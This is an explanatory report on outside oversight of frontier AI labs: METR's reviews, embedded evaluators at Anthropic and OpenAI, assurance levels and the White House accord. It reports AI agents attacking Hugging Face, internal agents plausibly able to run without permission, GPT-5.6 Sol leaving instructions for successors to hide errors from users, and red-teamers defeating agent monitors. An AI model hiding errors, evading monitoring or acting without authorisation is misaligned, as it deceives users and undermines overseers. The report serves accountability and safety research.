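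The August risk report also covers some models that Anthropic had not released, so a review of it could in principle be published before those models came out. But METR published its review of the research section on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. Major new models usually appear about that far apart, so a newer model may well be in use by the time such a review is published.

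METR tests some models before release. It published summaries of what it calls predeployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These evaluations come early enough to inform the launch decision, but short timelines can limit them. In April 2025, METR complained that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple software for running the model as an agent. It expected that the model would have performed better with more work. A hurried test can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them.

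### The Frontier Risk Report

Testing a model just before launch also reveals little about how the developer has already been using it. In February and March 2026, METR instead assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The assessment went through four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.
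2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a single public report on all four.

METR asked whether developers' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have done so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

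METR chose to assess companies at intervals because the risk it was studying can arise before a model is released. Suppose a company starts using a new agent internally in January and releases it in May. An evaluator who arrives in late April to test the model for release has missed nearly four months in which the agent was already writing code and running experiments. If the company never releases the model, the evaluator may not come at all. Many safeguards, such as the monitoring system and the rules on what agents may do without permission, also belong to the company rather than to any one model. A reviewer who examines one model at a time would either check them repeatedly or miss them.

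A disadvantage of periodic assessments is that, unlike assessments tied to a release, they are not timed to a decision the company must make. A company that dislikes the findings can carry on as before, and the findings affect a particular release only if someone inside the company connects them to it.

The companies could not veto the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

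METR was unusually frank about the remaining weaknesses. A company could leave the exercise for any reason, without the public being told, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, the report would have covered four without mentioning the fifth. METR does not report that this happened.

A company could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers.

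METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader observed in a comment on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

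Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. Avoiding comparisons between the four companies is harder to defend from the public's point of view, because a customer or regulator would want to know if one had much worse monitoring than the rest. Naming such a company might also have pushed it to improve. But METR had no legal right to the information, and the company might have refused to take part next time.

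### Six days at OpenAI

METR next had to reconstruct a past incident. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such events. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

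OpenAI let METR attempt something like this in August. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report, includes METR's statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from any redactions noted in the report. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

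The investigators mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This limit is reasonable for a short inquiry, but it gives the company under investigation a large say in which questions the investigators can answer. For example, they might miss a warning sign from before that week.

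The team had three people and six days to review the evidence, which included more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents. To read them all, each person would have had to get through about 3,900 a day, in addition to the agents' own transcripts. The team therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. This made the inquiry possible, but it also introduced a source of error that the team had little time to check. Anthropic's July search, which also relied on AI agents, had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

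According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. Any investigator, human or machine, who took every transcript as accurate would have drawn some wrong conclusions.

Even so, the team published a detailed account within about six weeks of the attack, including the finding that about 700 agents took part. METR could not order OpenAI to act on the findings, but people with authority can use what is made public. California's complaint against OpenAI in November used the same figure. Unlike METR, a state can demand documents and ask a court for an order.

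### Four levels of assurance

A six-day investigation, a review of one document and several months of questions justify different degrees of confidence, though news reports may describe all of them as independent reviews. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. An auditor would state the level along with the conclusion.

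The levels depend mainly on how much the auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company she examines. To see what each level might involve, suppose a developer claims that no employee can copy its best model without approval from two managers.

- At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. She might read the approval rule and a set of records the company has chosen. She could then say that the evidence she saw supports the claim for that model.
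- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. She might choose the records herself, interview the managers and check other places where the company stores models. She could then say that the rule appears to work in practice throughout the company.
- At AAL-3 she takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. She might test the software that produces the records, in case someone can copy a model without leaving one. Her conclusion would then depend much less on the company's own record-keeping.
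- At AAL-4 she can rule out deception by the company on any point that matters. She could say that the company has not, for example, hidden a second copy of the model from her.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best that current practice had achieved. They wanted every frontier developer to start there and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot projects to change that.

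METR's 2025 review fits their description of current practice. METR saw a good deal of private material but relied on Anthropic's answers for much of it, and when it tried to check those answers, it reached one employee. The Frontier Risk Report has some features of AAL-2, because METR examined how whole companies used and monitored their agents. But the companies could still withdraw silently and keep details out of the public report.

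A favourable result also means more at higher levels of the scale. "We found no evidence of a breach" means little at AAL-1 if the company chose which records to show, but at AAL-4 it would mean almost the same as "no breach occurred". No level gives the auditor a say in whether the company releases a model.

Brundage and colleagues hope that others will give audits more force. Government agencies could require an audit before they buy a model, and insurers could take the results into account. A developer that ignored a bad result might then lose a contract or its insurance, even if no law prevented the release. Auditors would give the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

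### When developers want outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, takes a narrower view. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and says this can complement a developer's internal process but cannot replace it. Its guidance describes what members do or have considered doing and sets no requirements. The guidance doesn't cover broader auditing or checks on regulatory compliance.

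The Forum sees three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, examining its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. They can test the same safety claim with methods of their own, including attempts to defeat a safeguard. They can also supply skills or staff that the company lacks, for instance in a specialised or classified field.

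METR's reviews of risk reports rely mostly on documents. As the Forum rightly notes, such reviews can miss weaknesses that hands-on testing would find, because documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress.

The Forum considers outside assessment especially valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous capability threshold, or when the developer is using a new kind of safeguard. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check of selected results may be enough. The developer chooses when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

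This caution has practical reasons. Few organisations can do the work well, and the field lacks technical standards, so different assessors' results may not be comparable. Sharing secrets with more people also creates more opportunities for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

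The Forum's position relies on the developer to recognise when a model is close to a threshold, but that judgement may itself need an outside check. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it could say so only because Anthropic had given it access. Under the Forum's approach, a developer that wrongly believes its model is far from a threshold will see little need for a thorough assessment. Brundage and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by making AAL-1 the baseline for all frontier developers, but companies could still refuse unless a law, a customer or an insurer required the audit.

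## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems for a period, instead of testing a model from outside or reading a report about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit them in autumn 2026, after their chief executives promised access like an employee's. Six people from METR now have roughly that level of access at Anthropic. OpenAI has chosen four organisations and given each a narrower task.

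### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise on 12 September, in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman used the phrase "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

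Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

In a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said access meant that evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could notice that it sometimes lied about its work but would not know why. With the broader access, she could look for the cause in the training data, read what the engineers had written about it, and ask whoever approved the fix.

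The pledges followed the attack on Hugging Face. Many researchers, including some at Apollo Research, believe that outsiders stationed at OpenAI to follow its safety tests could have prevented the attack, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. That is possible but hard to show. OpenAI's own staff were already there and did not prevent it. An outsider would have had to look at the right records at the right time and persuade someone with authority to stop the test.

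### The dispute over publication

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on.

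Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

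Neither reply removes the difficulty. A right to approve a new firm's reports is editorial control, even if it is temporary. Redaction can also weaken a report without changing its conclusion, because the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes because a training exercise rewarded results that looked clean. The design of the exercise caused the problem, but it is also valuable to competitors. If the developer redacts it, readers will learn that the model hides mistakes but will be unable to judge whether the developer has fixed the cause.

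Some contracts between AI companies and their evaluators already bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they matter more here because the public has few other ways to learn what happens inside the labs.

On 14 October METR made its own proposal to developers. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

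### The terms compared

Anthropic has arrangements with three outside organisations: METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological risks) and Faculty (the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture). OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
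| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | More limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
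| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, after redactions, on released models only |

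### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may dispute the redactions in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

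METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' neural network architecture.

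Under new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR's 20 October review of one section of the August risk report still fell under an arrangement that let Anthropic block the whole text. Anthropic can now require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the missing material. Readers would then know about the disagreement but could not tell who was right.

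Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

SecureBio has weaker rights. It had published a pilot review of the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the August review. A trial period is a reasonable way for a company to learn whether it can trust an outsider with dangerous biological information, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to worry about how Anthropic will receive its criticism.

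### Who pays

METR funds its own work at Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. Free tokens save METR money, although evaluators could not easily test an unreleased model without help from the model's owner.

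Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money but leaves the personal ties, which are hard to avoid in a small field. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes.

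Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the developer, for instance by having no shares in it or funding from it. Accenture does not meet the funding condition, because Anthropic is paying for its work directly. Anthropic said the importance and urgency of the task justified this, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, or $200 million a year. METR recently raised much less, about $71 million in commitments over six months, though this was a large amount for a nonprofit.

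The sums involved give Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic cited this experience as an advantage. That experience may well help Faculty find faults that appear only when a large company uses a model. But a firm that sells AI projects also benefits when customers trust AI, and this conflict of interest is greater if the projects use Anthropic's models.

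Accenture's arrangement is not exclusive. The company plans to work with other developers, and Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In September the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the arrangement protects that trust.

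### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It offered evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, but only as each evaluation required.

#### Apollo Research

Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI has already seen signs of this during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

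Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- if a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Checking the first claim requires evidence from training that outsiders seldom see. Apollo Research has argued for such access in a post on training-run assessments, listed in its *All Science Papers*. These assessments cover how a model develops, including its intermediate checkpoints, training exercises and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo considers tests of the final version insufficient for detecting scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A model might cheat openly halfway through training and later learn to cheat only when nobody is checking. The final version could then pass every test,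 but an earlier checkpoint would show where the cheating began.

At OpenAI, Apollo can query checkpoints and study the relevant code, data, rewards and reasoning, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

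Apollo would have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps that agreement, since it cannot search freely for what is missing. It therefore wants future employee-level access to all relevant data and records, even if a developer tries to conceal them. In an example repeated by TecnoAndroid, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, said that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider needs the training data to know whether the developer trained it to pass.

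#### METR

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has limited METR to this run, but METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, which is useful for finding problems nobody thought to list in a contract.

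The companies have only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. It would build on work that METR reported in October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to make models safer. Goodfire's researchers will also publish some of what they learn.

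Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that the firm values its independence. But Goodfire's work will help OpenAI's engineers more directly than it will help the public judge OpenAI.

#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, gives the fullest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly).

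OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. Transluce will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

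Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if the redactions seriously affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has kept for internal use. The public may know least about these models, and outside testing just before release would not have covered them.

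If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive its full findings.

Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

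### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator things that aren't written down, such as which warnings a team ignored or which test nobody trusts. OpenAI's rules for Apollo make such conversations harder to arrange and use.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If, for example, an unapproved engineer approached an Apollo researcher to talk about a week when her team turned off a monitoring system, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her.

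Even if the engineer is on the list, Apollo cannot publish what she says on her word alone. It needs either a formal confirmation from OpenAI, which the agreement calls an attestation, or independent proof, such as a week-long gap in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Asking the company to confirm an employee's account is reasonable, because employees make mistakes, and someone on one team may not know why another team turned a system off. But it can also reveal who spoke, especially if only a few people knew, and an employee who expects this may say nothing. METR requested private interviews so that evaluators could hear from staff without the company present. Anthropic came closer to this by encouraging its staff to talk openly with METR than OpenAI did with its approved list.

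OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, and that it has a process for giving statements about what evaluators learn informally. How well this works will depend on how often and how quickly OpenAI agrees. Apollo could report this, because OpenAI has allowed it to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

### What findings can do to a release

Under the reported terms of the two programmes, evaluators have the right to see, test and publish, but they cannot delay or stop a release. Each company still decides whether to release a model and remains responsible for that decision.

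Transluce has access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This access is the closest thing to a link between an evaluator and the authority to stop a release. Suppose that in its third week, with the launch due in ten days, Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss half of an unreleased model's lies. Transluce cannot publish the result, because the model is still internal. It can take its concern to the committee at once, and the committee can order a delay. If the committee does nothing, the launch goes ahead. Transluce does not explain whether it could publish the result once the model is no longer internal.

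METR influences Anthropic mainly by publishing its findings. It can warn the public about a danger that Anthropic has played down, and Anthropic would then have to defend its decision. But as with METR's earlier reviews, a report published after a launch comes too late to affect that launch.

Evaluators can also influence a release before anyone publishes anything. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that developers usually test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. An embedded evaluator can join this cycle much earlier than one who arrives just before launch. If METR finds a fault while a model is still in training, OpenAI can correct it more easily than it could after announcing a launch date.

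The evaluators acknowledge that their work cannot guarantee safety. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, and Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight. Such caution is sensible given the state of the science. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together. Embedded evaluators will often have to assess several agents working together, because the companies now use their own models that way.

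### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In the NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine working at a company without Slack and being allowed to discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

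Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The access also has limits. Transluce will read models' unedited reasoning, which outsiders seldom see, but only for a few models. METR will study a very important training run in detail, but OpenAI chose the run. None of the four evaluators can follow a problem from one project to another without negotiating a new agreement, as an employee can.

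OpenAI also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and said it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its plan with Transluce for 2027 makes that expectation more credible. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. But he concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention the pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right that OpenAI has not yet delivered employee-like access.

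OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got employee-level access, and called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

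Korbak had inside knowledge of the earlier investigation, so his view of what evaluators need deserves weight. His dismissal may make other employees less frank when they answer Apollo's questions, because they may remember that he had worked closely with outside investigators. It could have this effect whatever OpenAI's reasons were, and it does not by itself show that OpenAI punished him or his colleagues for helping outsiders.

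### Dependence on the company

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluation but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

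The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this pressure can work. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, by which time the work had grown to six days. OpenAI's first set of records was incomplete, but to its credit, it supplied better ones when the investigators asked.

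OpenAI then commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk that a harsh one would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

It is reasonable to worry that a developer might deny evaluators further access after a severe report, and no conflict-of-interest form would reveal this pressure. A legal right of entry would remove much of it, because the developer could not shut them out.

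### Small teams

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's programme on the grounds that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that Anthropic's comparison with banks works against it, because large banks host whole teams of inspectors who follow procedures established over decades. Six people, he said, would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read.

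A small team can learn a good deal about misbehaviour by reading transcripts if the misbehaviour is frequent. If six people each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a day, they read 3,000 in ten working days. By the 3/n rule, finding no sign of a problem in them would suggest that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts.

Rare incidents are another matter. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, it found four serious incidents. Suppose that each left evidence in only one transcript and that evaluators read a random fraction f of the total. The probability of missing any one incident is 1 − f, so the probability of missing all four is about (1 − f)^4. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05:

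(1 − f)^4 = 0.05

f ≈ 0.53

The team would have to read more than half of the transcripts, about 254 million. At 300 a day, this would take over 3,000 years. Evaluators looking for rare events therefore need AI systems to do most of the reading, or informed employees to tell them where to look. Limits on interviews make a small team even less effective.

Small teams do better when they test a particular safeguard. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One way through is enough for an attacker, and enough for a tester to prove that a safeguard can fail. Proving that no other way exists would take far more people and might still be impossible.

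Krell wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable, but METR may struggle to supply them. Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that it cannot hire enough researchers despite its funding, and Business Standard describes the slow growth in the number of qualified evaluators as METR's most immediate concern. Because METR works at both companies, expanding one programme may leave fewer evaluators for the other.

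### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

The evaluators have tried to set common terms so that none has to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories called for independent control of findings, broad access, protection from retaliation and rules against conflicts of interest.

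Under those rules, Anthropic could pay Faculty a fixed fee for its evaluations, because the payment would not depend on the findings. It would be a problem if other parts of Accenture did substantial consulting work for Anthropic, because the letter rules out other significant business with a developer. METR and Transluce meet the financial conditions more easily because they take no payment for their assessments. OpenAI does not own Goodfire, which refused its reported offer, but a large contract to improve OpenAI's training would raise the same question about other business.

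The financial rules are easier to satisfy than the rules on access and publication, which require the developer to give something up. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the signatories asked for. SecureBio does not control the publication of its own review, and Transluce cannot publish findings about internal models.

The Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. The standard, which METR staff helped write, covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare what each company allowed, such as whether evaluators chose their own interviewees or met only people the company had approved.

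A company can accept a disclosure standard and still restrict an evaluator's access, because the standard only requires the evaluator to report the restrictions. But disclosure makes them harder to conceal with a word like "embedded". When Transluce's report appears, readers will be able to check OpenAI's description of deep access against a list of the requests OpenAI refused.

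## Audits of company controls: the White House accord and state laws

In an audit of controls, an outside firm checks whether a company has sensible safety procedures and follows them. This differs from approving a model, which means deciding that people may use that particular model, so a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

A developer can follow its own safety rule, and an auditor can accurately report this, even though the developer's model is dangerous. Suppose a developer called Calder requires staff to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and its head of safety must sign the result before launch. An auditor looks at the last six releases. Each has a test record, a score under Calder's limit and a signature dated before launch day, so she reports that the control works. But the test is a set of 200 written questions about biology. None of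 them cover whether a model can talk an amateur through a laboratory procedure and correct his mistakes, which Calder's newest model can do.

An evaluator who tried out the model might have found this quickly, but she probably would not have noticed if the head of safety had been signing results without reading them. A control audit can find that kind of fault. The auditor might also have caught the weak test if she had been told to judge whether it was good enough, so how much an audit reveals about a model depends on the standard the auditor works to.

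### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about audits of this kind. An analysis in the National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company has internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the possibility that a model might hack into systems in ways nobody intended.
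2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

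Some signatories already had parts of this system. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic pays an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own policy. The accord adds a public promise to have all four layers, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The third layer is the least defined. The accord does not set qualifications for auditors, rules for their independence, or methods for their tests. It does not require anyone to publish the results, and it gives the government no role in choosing or approving auditors. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm that checks signatures or a team of researchers who spend weeks attacking a monitoring system. OpenAI even counts Goodfire's work for its own researchers towards fulfilling the accord.

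The fourth layer is also vague about releases. Suppose Calder's auditor tells the board committee, a week before a launch, that the company's monitoring misses half of all attempts to misuse a model. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the fault, but the accord does not specify whether it should delay the launch until then.

The accord creates no legal duty, sets no legal penalty for companies that break it, and names no federal agency to supervise compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". Outsiders might not learn of a breach, because the audit reports can stay private. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, a state might be able to sue it for deception, as California is suing OpenAI over its statements about safety. Such a case would rest on state law and the false statement, not on the accord.

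The accord also suggests that governments may later want to turn these steps into laws or regulations. In July, Illinois had already written outside audits into law.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is their own plan for managing catastrophic risks (statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*).

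Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report on its models, including details such as their intended uses and restrictions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports must include the results of risk assessments done under a large developer's framework and disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any". A developer that used no outside evaluators can therefore disclose that and release the model.

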